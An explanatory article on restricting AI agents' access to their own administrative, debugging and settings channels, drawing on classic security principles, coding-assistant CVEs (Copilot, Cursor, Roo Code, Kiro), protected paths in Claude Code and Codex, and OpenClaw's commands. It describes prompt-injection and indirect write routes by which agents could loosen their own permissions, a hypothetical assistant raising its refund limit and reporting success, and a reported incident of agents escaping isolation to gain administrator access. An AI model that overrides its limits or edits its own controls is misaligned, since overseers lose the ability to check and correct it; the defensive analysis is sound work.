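# Restricting AI systems' access to their own administrative and debugging interfaces

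## Administrative, debugging and logging channels and who can reach them

A company's staff maintain a deployed AI system through administrative, debugging and logging channels that customers never see. An administrative interface is any channel for changing a system's settings, permissions, accounts or running state. A debugging interface shows or alters a program's internal state so that developers can find faults. A logging channel carries records of events into a store where people can read them later.

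Ordinary business software also has administrative, debugging and logging channels, and its operators restrict them to a few trusted people. This is harder in systems that use a language model (a program that takes in text and produces more text), because developers have to keep out part of the system itself. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it text, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. A model with a harness and tools that can take actions over several steps is called an agent. Developers want to use the channels while keeping the agent out of them, even though the agent may be running on the same machine that stores its settings.

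### A customer-service assistant and its channels

A hypothetical retailer has a customer-service assistant on its website. A model server runs the language model, which takes in text and produces text. The harness connects that server to everything else. The tools are small programs that look up an order, issue a refund or save a file. They run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and networks the code inside can reach. A settings store holds the assistant's standing instructions, the list of tools it may use and the largest refund it may issue without a person's approval, say £50. A log store keeps the record. Staff use a web page, the administrator's console, to change settings and look into conversations that went wrong.

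A customer writes that a £32 kettle arrived broken. The harness adds the message to the standing instructions and sends both to the model server. The model replies with a request to look up the order. The harness checks the request against the settings, starts the look-up tool in the sandbox, returns the result to the model and adds an entry to the log. In the next round the model requests a refund, which is under the limit, and in the round after that it writes an apology to the customer. The model has had no direct contact with the settings, the tools or the log. Joshi (2026) calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision" in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of 30 design decisions that he compiled largely while building his own desktop harness.

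Access to a channel can mean permission to read it, write to it or invoke it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access and contrasts permission to read with permission to write. It also describes protected subsystems, whose procedures other programs may call only at designated entry points. Invoke access is the right to make such a call. For example, the model may invoke the refund tool with an order number and an amount, but it cannot read the payment credentials inside the tool or write to the ledger behind it.

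The table below shows a sensible allocation for the retailer. In the model's column, access means whatever the harness shows the model or does at its request. In the last column, it means what the tools' code can do while it runs.

| Channel | Developers | Harness | Model | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settings store | Read; write through the console | Read | Read only the instructions and tool descriptions that the harness passes on | None |
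| Saved approvals ("always allow this") | Read and write | Read; write only when a person answers | None | None |
| Administrator's console | Invoke, with a personal login | None | None | None |
| Model server, text requests | Invoke, for tests | Invoke | None | None |
| Model server, management and debugging requests | Read and invoke, when switched on | None | None | None |
| Harness's debugging output | Read and invoke | Write | Read a short error message | None |
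| Log store | Read | Add entries, never change them | None | None |
| Order and refund tools | Read and write the code; invoke in tests | Invoke | Invoke through the harness | Read and write a working folder |

Even the developers cannot edit the log, since a record its readers can alter is poor evidence of what happened. Read access alone can also do harm, because the log holds other customers' conversations and a dump of the harness's memory may contain passwords.

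### How a model comes within reach of its own controls

Operating systems attach permissions to user accounts. When a harness starts a tool, the tool usually runs as a child process, which by default inherits the harness's account, environment variables (named values that sometimes include passwords) and network connection. If the retailer's harness runs under an account that can change the settings file, a file-writing tool under the same account can change it too. More generally, Joshi writes that a process outside the sandbox that shares a person's user account can read any file the person can. Many harnesses also have built-in file tools that run inside the harness's own process, so a sandbox that wraps only child processes does not restrict them.

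Network restrictions have the same weakness. Engineers often set a management channel to accept requests only from the machine it runs on, to keep outsiders out, but a tool running on that machine can still reach it. Credentials leak to such tools in much the same way. Joshi proposes removing variables whose names suggest they hold secrets from every command's environment, and making settings channels reject the agent's credential. To test the rejection, he suggests calling each channel with the person's credential and then with the agent's, and checking that only the first call succeeds.

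An agent typically has the same access to all its tools whether or not the current task needs them, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). This is convenient, but it makes the problem worse. If an engineer added a diagnostic tool during testing and forgot to remove it, the retailer's assistant could use it as easily as the order look-up.

### Reasons to withhold the channels

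The most mundane reason to restrict access is that models make mistakes, even when a request is reasonable and nobody intends harm. For example, a customer might write "please reset my settings", meaning her newsletter preferences, and the assistant might reset its own settings instead. If the assistant can't reach its settings store, the same mistake only produces an error message and a slightly confused customer.

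Prompt injection happens when a model follows an outsider's text as an instruction instead of treating it as data. For example, a complaint to the retailer might include a sentence that poses as an order from the IT department. Databases had a comparable weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form could run as a database command. Programmers addressed it by sending the command and the data separately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, explains that this fix does not work for language models because they process instructions and data together, as one stream of text fragments. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore treats prompt injection as a residual risk that no product can fully remove. It says the worst case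 is equivalent to giving an attacker direct access to the system's tools. If those tools can reach the console, an outsider could gain an administrator's powers.

Write access to stored settings is especially valuable to an outside attacker because the effect lasts. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks, one of which exploited a flaw in ChatGPT's macOS app that let text from an untrusted document or website enter the app's stored memories about its user. The damage continued through the user's later conversations.

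A model may also understand its limits and exceed them to complete its task. Suppose the broken kettle had cost £70. The refund tool returns an error, and an assistant with write access to the settings raises the limit to £70, pays the customer and reports success. The customer was owed the money, but the retailer wanted a person to check any refund above £50, and refunds of up to £70 will now go through unchecked. There is evidence of much more serious behaviour. In July 2026, during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI with some of the models' safeguards disabled, agents got past their isolation while pursuing evaluation tasks, compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, no external attacker directed them.

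The same work argues that security limits should hold whether a forbidden action comes from outside manipulation, a model's error or misaligned objectives. This is useful in practice because an engineer reading the log afterwards may be unable to tell which of these led to the raised refund limit, and a control that works against all three does not require her to know.

### Four principles from 1975

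Most of the methods for restricting these channels are old. Levchenko (2017), in *CSE 127*, a lecture on computer security, reproduces Saltzer and Schroeder's list of eight design principles for protection mechanisms. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) still treats the list as the canonical reference and describes its own design for agents as applying the same principles in a new setting. Four of the eight directly concern who can reach an administrative or debugging interface.

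Least privilege means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for it is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that it shortens investigations, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. The retailer's look-up tool therefore gets a database account that can only read orders, and if no tool needs a command line, the sandbox does not contain one. The principle is harder to apply to a general-purpose agent, whose job changes with each request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* argues that a language model in effect represents all possible programs at once, so there is no fixed list of privileges it needs. A customer-service assistant is easier to restrict, because its designers know in advance that it will never need to administer anything.

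Saltzer and Schroeder credit the principle of fail-safe defaults to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They argue that a faulty mechanism for granting access tends to refuse someone, who complains, so the fault is noticed quickly, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The retailer's harness should therefore hold a list of permitted tools instead of forbidden ones, and a management function that arrives with a software update should stay out of reach until somebody adds it to the list. Debugging interfaces should stay off until a person with authority deliberately switches them on.

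Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. The 1975 text extends this beyond normal operation to initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which is when administrative and debugging channels are used most. A harness that checks each refund but accepts any settings file it finds after a crash fails this requirement during recovery. The principle also presupposes a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, so the console must be able to distinguish an administrator's credential from the assistant's. Saved results of earlier checks must be updated when authority changes. If an administrator withdraws the refund tool at two o'clock, a conversation that began at ten to two must lose it as well.

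The fourth principle, separation of privilege, comes from a 1973 observation by R. Needham. A mechanism that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs only one, because separate people or programs can hold the keys, and then no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to compromise it. Saltzer and Schroeder give bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples. At the retailer, the assistant might draft a change to its own instructions that takes effect only when a member of staff approves it in the console. That arrangement fails if the harness stores the staff member's login beside its own, since one intrusion would then yield both keys. It also depends on the staff member reading what she approves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts human operators among the weak links, and Joshi would have each approval request show the harness's own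 warning before the agent's description, because a dangerous command can come with a calm explanation.

### The confused deputy

A program that holds more than one person's authority can pass every permission check and still do damage by using the wrong one. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates this with a story about debugging output at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story nearly true.

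Users of Tymshare's compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging information. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file in its home directory, so it gave the compiler permission to write in that directory, which also held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging information, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

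Hardy argues that the compiler acted with authority from both the user and the company but could not specify which authority it was using for which file. Tymshare first added a way for the program to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last counted, the rule for whether a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He favours capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and authorise the holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a token for the output file and the company gives it another for the statistics file, so the compiler cannot confuse one's authority with the other's.

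The retailer's assistant is a deputy of the same kind, acting for both the customer and the shop. Suppose it can save a transcript under a file name the customer chooses. If the customer gives the name of the settings file, and the harness's account can write to that file, the harness uses the shop's authority to save the transcript there. In a capability-style design, the harness opens a new file in the customer's own area and gives the saving tool access only to that file. Order look-ups can similarly take the customer's identity from the website login, so that an account number in the model's text cannot widen the search.

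A language model is a harder deputy to fix than Hardy's compiler, which engineers could rewrite to keep its authorities separate. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports the NCSC's view that a language model is "inherently confusable", with no built-in distinction between data and instruction. The harness and the operating system therefore have to keep the authorities separate.

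### Instructions and technical barriers

The retailer could use the assistant's standing instructions to forbid it from changing the refund limit, but this works only as far as the model complies. The retailer could also run the tools under an account that has no permission to write to the settings store. This is a technical barrier, so an attempt to write will fail regardless of what the model has read, misread or decided.

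Anthropic makes this distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. Permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", whereas guidance in a prompt or a project's instruction file affects what the model tries to do but not what the harness allows. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) classifies such guidance as text visible to the model and holds that mandatory checks need controls outside the model's discretion. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how these enforced rules often come in layers, with organisation-level limits that individual projects cannot override. Head office could set the £50 cap at that level so that a regional support team could not raise it.

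A barrier's strength depends on where it is enforced. The University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code distinguishes permission rules, which the Claude Code program evaluates before a tool runs, from sandbox limits, which the operating system's kernel imposes on a shell command whatever that command does. The difference matters most for rules that block a command by its wording. Anthropic warns that such a rule catches the form the model usually writes but is not a security boundary around the program, because the same program can be started in other ways. The sandbox also has a gap, because it covers shell commands and the processes they start but not Claude Code's built-in file-reading tool. Gertler and colleagues treat the two as controls that fail independently. A tool inside an intact sandbox could still refund every order of the day if the permissions allowed it, and no approval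 rule can contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox. Teaching slides from UT Austin likewise separate the question of what the agent can touch from the question of when it must ask.

A barrier may also fail to work as designed. When Joshi applied his 30-item checklist to his own harness, 11 items held, 14 did not and 5 went untested. The harness failed the rule that it must decide outright prohibitions before it consults anything else. It passed the tests for the rule that saved approvals must sit in a file the model cannot write. Those tests tried to write to the file from the file tools and from a sandboxed shell in every mode. Joshi rated his own harness and no one else did, though he had little to gain by reporting 14 failures.

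Some critics object that a sufficiently capable agent will find the holes in any barrier, and they can cite the July 2026 incident as a good example. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the barriers in that incident left indirect routes open, and that their failure does not show containment to be inherently ineffective. That is fair, but one failure also cannot show that better barriers would have held. The paper's stronger argument is about maintenance. People can inspect an explicit rule and check it against a specification. If they narrow what the rule permits, everything it already excluded stays excluded, provided that the enforcement works. Rewording an instruction to a model gives no such assurance. Instructions are still worth writing, because an assistant that knows it cannot raise a limit will tell the customer so and pass the case to a person.

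Barriers around files are the hardest to draw correctly. Indirect write access is the power to change something by writing a file that a more privileged program will act on. If the retailer's tools cannot open the settings store but can edit a startup script that the harness runs at its next restart, they can still change the settings. Joshi lists startup files among the things that a sandboxed command can write and that later run outside the sandbox. In coding assistants such as Copilot, Cursor and Kiro, the file was the assistant's own settings file. An agent that rewrites its own code, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, has to write files of this sort to do its job.

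## Copilot, Cursor and Kiro: coding assistants that could write to their own settings

A coding assistant is an agent that edits a software project's files and runs commands for a programmer. Most of its work is writing files in the project folder. Code editors also keep some of their own settings in that folder, so that everyone on the project shares them. Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, uses a subfolder called .vscode, which can hold a settings file and a list of tasks. Some of these tasks can start automatically when somebody opens the project folder.

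Keeping settings in the project folder was reasonable while only people edited it. Then vendors added assistants that could write project files, including the settings, without approval. Some of these settings files determined which commands an assistant could run without asking, and others determined which programs the editor started automatically. An assistant that needed approval to run a command could therefore get it run without approval by writing to one of these files. This can happen even when the assistant isn't hostile, and the published cases mostly concern prompt injection.

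### The vulnerability records

A publicly disclosed fault usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it across databases, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high.

In August 2025, Microsoft disclosed CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, classifies it as command injection that lets an attacker run code on the user's machine, and scores it 7.8. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. Microsoft's one-sentence description leaves out the mechanism, so the link to settings rests on an analysis by the security company Wiz, also titled *CVE-2025-53773*, which says Copilot could modify project files without approval,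 including the VS Code settings file.

Roo Code, another coding agent, had the fault in versions before 3.22.6, but only for users who had switched on automatic approval for writing files. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53536* (2025) gives it a severity score of 8.1. Some VS Code settings name a helper program that the editor runs, such as a syntax checker, so an agent that could write to those settings could also run programs. Users who had switched on automatic approval probably didn't realize that it would let the agent run commands without asking them.

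Two recorded vulnerabilities affect Cursor, a code editor built around an assistant. CVE-2025-54130 covers sensitive editor files, such as the settings file, in versions before 1.3.9. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54130* (2025) scores it 7.5, while Tenable's *CVE-2025-54130* rates it critical. CVE-2025-54135 covers the file that lists Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which are programs that give an assistant extra tools through a common standard. SecurityWeek's *Several Vulnerabilities Patched in AI Code Editor Cursor* reports a score of 8.6 and a fix in version 1.3. Cursor did not ask for approval when the assistant created this file. Aim Labs, which discovered the fault, found that Cursor also saved suggested changes to the file and acted on them before the user had accepted or rejected them.

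Amazon's editor, Kiro, had a similar fault in 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), a bulletin published by Amazon's cloud division on 2 June, attributes it to insufficient restrictions in the file-writing tool of versions before 0.11. The tool could write to "execution-sensitive paths" such as the editor's task list, and commands could then run when somebody opened the folder. AWS fixed the fault in version 0.11 and offered no workaround for older versions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.8 under version 3 of CVSS and 8.6 under version 4. The copy of the record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) shows no exploitation, but that assessment was made on the day of the bulletin and does not cover later months.

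Some reports confuse this fault with a separate one that Fishbein (2026) described in July in *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*. In the second fault, hidden text on a web page could lead Kiro to rewrite its configuration file. According to the security vendor Aviatrix, AWS fixed the second fault without a CVE number.

| Product | Record | CVSS score | Affected versions | What let the assistant reach the settings |
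|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | CVE-2025-53773 | 7.8 | Visual Studio 2022, 17.14.0 to before 17.14.12 | It could change project files without approval (Wiz's account) |
| Roo Code | CVE-2025-53536 | 8.1 | Before 3.22.6 | The user had approved all writing in advance |
| Cursor | CVE-2025-54130 | 7.5 | Before 1.3.9 | Creating a settings file needed no approval |
| Cursor | CVE-2025-54135 | 8.6 | Before 1.3 | Creating an MCP file needed no approval |
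| Amazon Kiro | CVE-2026-10591 | 8.8 | Before 0.11 | The file-writing tool did not exclude sensitive paths |

### Cursor's rule about new files

Cursor already had a partial safeguard for dotfiles, which are files whose names start with a dot. Many programs keep their configuration in them. According to INCIBE, the assistant in the affected versions needed approval to edit an existing dotfile in the project but not to create a new one, so it could add a settings file without approval if the project didn't have one yet.

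The rule makes sense as a way to protect a user's work, since a new file overwrites nothing. But it doesn't work as a restriction on settings, because the editor reads a new settings file the same way it reads an edited one. The unprotected case, creating a new settings file, was probably common, because many projects don't have one of their own.

A rule that protects settings therefore has to cover every operation that changes what a program will find at that path. This includes creating and editing files, as well as deleting them, since deleting a file that contains a prohibition can loosen a restriction. The rule also has to cover links, because a harmless-looking path can lead to a sensitive file. The editing tools in Anthropic's Claude Code refuse to write when the requested path is itself a link. If a folder in the path is a link, the permission check covers both the requested path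 and the file it leads to.

Approvals can fail in the same partial way. SecurityWeek describes a third Cursor fault, CVE-2025-54136 (severity score 7.2), that let somebody replace the contents of an MCP configuration after the user had approved it, without triggering a new warning. The harness applied the user's approval of the old contents to the new ones, which breaks Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation. The same article reports that the security firm BackSlash found at least four ways around Cursor's list of commands that required permission, a common problem with such lists.

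### Tracing indirect write access

An engineer can look for this kind of fault before anyone reports it. She first lists everything the assistant may write without a person's approval. Then she adds everything that any program reading those files can change, and repeats the step with the longer list until nothing new appears. In symbols, if W₀ is the first list, then

W₍ₙ₊₁₎ = Wₙ ∪ {everything that a program reading something in Wₙ can change}.

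The list never shrinks and a machine holds a finite number of files, so the process must stop. The design fails if the final list contains the assistant's own permissions. The test is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that a file can make any program that reads it use all of that program's powers.

Suppose a developer at the retailer uses a coding assistant to maintain the order look-up tool. The assistant's settings file is in her home folder, outside the project. The assistant's file-writing tool can write anywhere in the project except .vscode and .git, the folder where the version-control program Git keeps its records. The build tool, which turns source code into a finished program, runs in a sandbox that lets it write to the whole project folder. The developer runs Git herself, outside the sandbox. When she saves a version of her work, Git can start small programs called hooks,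 which are stored in .git.

| Step | Added to the list | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Source code, tests and build script | The assistant may write these without approval |
| 1 | .vscode and .git | The build tool reads the build script and can write to the whole project folder |
| 2 | The developer's home folder, including the assistant's settings file | Git runs the programs in .git under her account |
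| 3 | The assistant's permissions | The harness reads the settings file |
| 4 | Nothing | |

The design fails even though the file-writing tool stays within its restrictions, because the restriction on .git doesn't cover the build tool. An engineer can fix this by making .git and .vscode read-only for every process in the sandbox. Step 1 then adds only the build's output.

The sandbox doesn't fully solve the problem, because the developer will eventually run the finished look-up tool on her own machine to test it. If she runs it outside the sandbox, the assistant's code has her account's permissions and can reach her home folder again. This is awkward because the purpose of a coding assistant is to write code for people to run.

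She could run the finished program in a sandbox too, or read the code first, which works to the extent that she reads it carefully. Or her employer could keep the assistant's permissions in a file that her account cannot change. That would take the permissions off the list, but her home folder would still be on it, which is serious for other reasons.

### Protected paths

A protected path is a file or folder that the agent can't write to, or can write to only with a person's approval. Anthropic publishes an unusually long list of them for Claude Code. The list covers about ten folders, including .git, .vscode and Claude Code's own .claude, and nearly forty files. Many of the files have nothing to do with AI, such as the scripts a command-line shell runs at startup and the configuration of package managers, which download other people's code. They are listed because other programs read them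 and may run something as a result. In effect, Anthropic's engineers have done the first few steps of the indirect-access test by hand.

Claude Code can load add-ons called mods, and Claude can write mods for the user. A mod may approve actions on the user's behalf, so Anthropic protects the folder where Claude saves them. If a settings file is only a link, Anthropic also protects the file it points to. It leaves some parts of .claude writable, such as the notes that Claude keeps as memory between sessions. Those notes can mislead a later session, but they are text for the model and grant no permissions.

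Claude Code checks for protected paths before it applies the rules in its settings files that approve actions in advance, so a user cannot turn the protection off by adding a rule that permits all edits to .claude. If it applied those rules first, one approved change to the settings could remove the need for approval from every later change. When a prompt appears, the user can still allow edits to .claude for the rest of the session.

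In permission modes that prompt the user, the user decides whether to allow a write. In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews the write instead. The mode that bypasses permissions allows the write without a prompt, and Anthropic recommends that mode only for isolated environments.

Anthropic also limits which files can change the mode. A project's settings normally override a user's own settings for the starting mode, so a file in the project folder could otherwise loosen the assistant's permissions. Claude Code therefore ignores a project file's setting if it selects auto mode or bypass mode, but still applies it if it selects the mode in which Claude edits ordinary files without prompting.

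The main weakness is that the vendor has to anticipate every path that needs protection. A new programming tool may bring a new configuration file, and the assistant can write to that file until the vendor protects it. Another weakness is that some processes aren't covered. Anthropic warns that its rules denying access to a file apply to Claude Code's built-in file tools and the shell commands it recognises, but not to a script that opens the file directly. It directs users to the sandbox for a restriction that covers every process.

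### Settings folders that the sandbox keeps read-only

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, restricts commands mainly through a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can by default write to the workspace (the project folder and some temporary folders) but have no network access. Within the workspace, the sandbox keeps .git, .agents and .codex read-only, including everything inside them. If .git is a file that points to a folder elsewhere, the sandbox protects that folder too.

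The operating system enforces these limits on the commands Codex runs and the processes they start. The build tool in the worked example therefore could not write to .git, whatever the build script contained, whereas a rule that covered only the file-writing tool would not have stopped it.

However, the list is much shorter than Anthropic's and does not include .vscode. If the developer opens the project in an editor that starts programs from that folder, she needs to protect it herself, because Codex does not ask before writing inside the workspace. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows how to do this with a profile that makes the workspace writable but keeps .devcontainer, the folder for development containers, read-only. That profile still allows everything by default, with exceptions. A stricter profile would name the few folders the assistant may write to, so that an unfamiliar settings file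 would be read-only until somebody added it. This would follow the principle of fail-safe defaults, but it would interrupt the developer whenever a task required a file somewhere new.

OpenAI describes the default as protecting .git whether it is a folder or a file, but .agents and .codex when each "exists as a directory". This does not make clear what happens in a project that has no .codex folder yet. Codex may handle that case safely by other means, but Cursor failed to protect a settings file that did not yet exist, so an administrator would do well to test how Codex behaves.

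### Settings owned by an administrator

Both vendors also let an organisation set limits that its developers, and therefore their assistants, cannot loosen. Anthropic's Claude Code has four scopes for settings: managed, user, project and local. Managed settings apply to every user of the machine, and the organisation's IT staff deploy them from a server, through the operating system's policy store, or as a system-level file.

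These settings matter most for the modes that remove other controls. Anthropic lets administrators use them to disable bypass mode and auto mode, and a user's or project's file cannot override that choice. Claude Code also applies rules that forbid an action before rules that allow it, so a project cannot permit something the organisation has forbidden. A project can make exceptions to its own prohibitions, but not to those in the managed file.

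Codex similarly separates the user's settings from the administrator's. A local file called config.toml holds the user's defaults, including the choice of sandbox mode, and a separate requirements file belongs to the administrator. OpenAI's account of how its own staff use Codex shows a requirements file that permits only the read-only and workspace-writing modes. Staff therefore cannot get full access by changing their own settings, and neither can an assistant that finds a way to edit them.

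Having an administrator own the settings file is the only one of these repairs that still works in the last part of the worked example, where the developer runs the assistant's code under her own account. Her account lacks permission to change the file. This protects less if she has administrator rights on her laptop, as many programmers do. The protection also depends on where the settings are stored. Claude Code keeps a copy of server-delivered settings in the user's own .claude folder, which the user's account can write to, so Anthropic includes that copy in its list of protected files.

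Managed settings are also narrower in purpose than the other repairs. They stop an assistant from loosening its own permissions, but don't by themselves stop it from writing to a task list that the editor will act on. To prevent both, an organisation has to require a sandbox in the administrator's file and make sure the sandbox protects the right folders.

### A control layer outside the assistant

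Organisations that use several assistants have to write the same policy in several formats. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) proposes managing this with a layer of ordinary software above the harness. The layer is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same decision, because it uses fixed checks rather than a model's judgement.

His implementation, Rel(AI)Build, keeps approved definitions of agents in a central registry. Each definition has a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from its contents that changes if the contents do. The installer recomputes the hash and stops if the result doesn't match. Each agent also belongs to one of five permission tiers, from read-only to unrestricted, and the software won't install an agent that declares tools above its tier. It then translates the definition into the formats of seven coding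 tools.

Madatha tested these checks with faults he planted himself. The software caught all 10 altered files, all 15 agents with excessive tool permissions and all 20 forbidden commands and paths. He acknowledges that this shows only that the detectors match inputs built to trigger them, and does not measure their performance in real use. He also did not measure effects on developers.

The design has the same problem as the products it governs. For Claude Code and Cursor, the installer places its command-screening scripts in the project's own .claude and .cursor folders and enables them in the settings there. The scripts keep working only while the assistant cannot edit those folders, so they depend on the harness's protected paths or a sandbox. Another file records what the software has installed, with a stamp meant to reveal changes. By default, any process running under the same user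 account can read the stamp's key and forge the stamp, so Madatha claims only that the stamp detects accidental or automated corruption.

The paper also surveys 10,008 public GitHub repositories (project folders shared online) and finds 6,145 configuration files for AI agents, of which 58 per cent had never changed since their first version. Only 31 declared explicit permissions. Madatha treats this last figure as only indicative, because the program that searched for declarations was unreliable and the count is small. The figure also doesn't show that the other projects ran without limits, since a user's or administrator's permission settings would not appear in a public repository.

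His main result is that 10.1 per cent of the tracked files were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories, after adjusting for projects that began as copies of others. He presents this as evidence that agent configurations spread without anyone keeping track of them. But of the 30,581 files in the count, 24,436 are GitHub Actions workflows, an older kind of automation file that need not involve AI. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often people copy agent configurations in particular.

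### Approval fatigue

Protected paths often rely on asking the user for approval, as do most of the older controls on coding assistants. A common objection is that people who answer the same question all day stop reading it. Suppose the retailer's developer approves 80 harmless commands before lunch, and the 81st request, which looks much like the others, is to change a file in .vscode. She may approve it without thinking, and her approval will still be recorded as a human check.

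The products suggest that vendors take this seriously. Some of Claude Code's command prompts let the user approve similar commands permanently or switch to auto mode. A permanent approval becomes a rule in the project's local settings file, so an approval given when the user is tired can still apply after the session ends. Anthropic is more cautious about file edits, and approvals for those expire with the session. Roo Code's fault affected only people who had gone further and approved all writing in advance.

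Sandbox rules can reduce the number of approval prompts, because the harness has less reason to ask about a command when the operating system confines it to the project folder and blocks the network. OpenAI describes a default for Codex in which the agent edits files and runs commands in the workspace without asking, and requests approval only to go beyond it. If 3 of the developer's 81 requests cross that boundary, she has only 3 prompts to read and is more likely to notice an odd one.

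I find no flaw in this reply as far as it goes, but it raises the stakes for the protected folders.

The sandbox lets the assistant make ordinary edits without asking for approval, so the assistant can also change a settings file that somebody forgot to protect. Fewer prompts are safe only if the design passes the indirect-access test. By default, Claude Code can also retry a sandboxed command outside the sandbox, and a rule that allows the command can approve the retry without a prompt. Anthropic provides a strict mode that turns off these retries.

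Vendors have also begun to use a second model to review actions in place of a user tired of approval prompts. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, where a classifier reviews risky actions. The classifier does not see the results of the assistant's tool calls, so hostile text in a web page cannot reach it directly. After it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Codex has an optional reviewer that checks only requests that already need approval. If the review fails or times out, the request does not go ahead.

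Madatha objects to this approach in principle, arguing that one unpredictable component cannot be trusted to control another. This objection seems too strong for routine commands, where an imperfect reviewer that reads every request may do better than a person who has stopped reading them. It is more convincing for the assistant's own settings, where one wrong approval can weaken all later checks. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", yet in that mode the classifier can approve most writes to protected paths. Users who don't want this can start Claude Code in a restricted session, where the classifier cannot approve those writes.

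## OpenClaw: a personal agent with commands to reconfigure itself

OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through ordinary chat apps. It was released under that name in January 2026. OpenClaw deliberately lets its owner, and to some extent the agent itself, change its settings, whereas Cursor and Kiro gave their assistants access to settings files by mistake. An owner who is away from home can therefore repair the agent from her phone. Allowing these changes is risky because the same program also handles web pages, strangers' messages and other text that nobody has checked.

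### The parts that the agent can change

The gateway is a process that stays running on the owner's machine and connects chat channels such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord to a language model. It handles most of the harness's functions, including controlling who may give commands and running the tools that the model requests. These tools can read and write files, run shell commands, control a browser and schedule jobs. Plugins add more tools and run inside the gateway's process, so OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises owners to treat plugins as trusted code.

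The agent's memory and standing instructions are text files in a folder called the workspace. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), a study of attacks on such agents, tests AGENTS.md, SOUL.md, USER.md and MEMORY.md, along with the files that describe the agent's skills. The agent has to write to the workspace to remember anything, and this access also lets it rewrite its own instructions. A separate settings file, openclaw.json, determines which tools the agent has, whether they run in a sandbox and who counts as the owner.

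Whether the agent can also write to openclaw.json depends largely on the session's permission mode. OpenClaw's *Session permission modes* describes four. Read-only mode removes the writing tools and the shell. Two middle modes restrict the file tools to one folder and send unfamiliar shell commands for review, by a person in one mode and by a second model in the other. Full access removes both the folder limit and the review, so the agent's ordinary file tools can write to openclaw.json unless a sandbox or another restriction stops them. OpenClaw's documentation describes full access without a sandbox as a common setup for a personal agent.

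An owner who wants something stricter can run the tools in a sandbox and choose whether they can write to the workspace, only read it, or not access it at all. Once the sandbox is on, the default is no access. Outside the sandbox, the owner should check the settings herself, because OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent from page to page about whether the tool that applies batches of edits can write outside the workspace by default.

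### Commands that a person types

The owner can also change settings by sending a message that starts with a slash. The gateway handles these administrative commands without using the model to interpret them. OpenClaw's *Configuration — chat commands* lists the defaults, and *Slash commands* describes what each command does.

| Command | Default | Who may use it once enabled | How long the change lasts |
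|---|---|---|---|
| /config (settings) | Off | Owner | Permanent; the gateway writes it to openclaw.json |
| /mcp (servers that supply extra tools) | Off | Owner | Permanent; saved with the settings |
| /plugins | Off | Owner, for any change | Permanent; installs plugins or switches them on and off |
| /debug (trial settings) | Off | Owner | Temporary; held in memory only |
| /bash (shell commands) | Off | People on a separate list for elevated access | Depends on the command |
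| /restart | On | Authorised senders | A single restart, with no change to settings |

The owner is whoever controls the chat accounts on an explicit list in the settings, separate from the list of people who may use ordinary commands. To allow shell access, the owner must turn on the shell command, enable elevated access, and name the people who may use it on each channel. The settings command is less guarded in that, once it is on, every channel accepts changes from the owner unless she has disabled them there.

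Keeping a command off by default protects mainly against people. If somebody takes over the owner's Telegram account, the gateway will treat that person as the owner, but it will still reject /config if she has left it off. She can leave it off for months, turn it on from the computer when she needs it, and then turn it off again.

The temporary command needs nearly as much care as the permanent ones. A /debug override takes effect immediately and lasts until the owner resets it or the gateway stops. This makes it useful for testing, because a restart clears a mistaken setting. But one of OpenClaw's examples uses it to change which WhatsApp numbers the agent accepts messages from. If the owner allows the wrong number for ten minutes, the agent might send that person a file or save something false to its memory, and resetting the override would undo neither.

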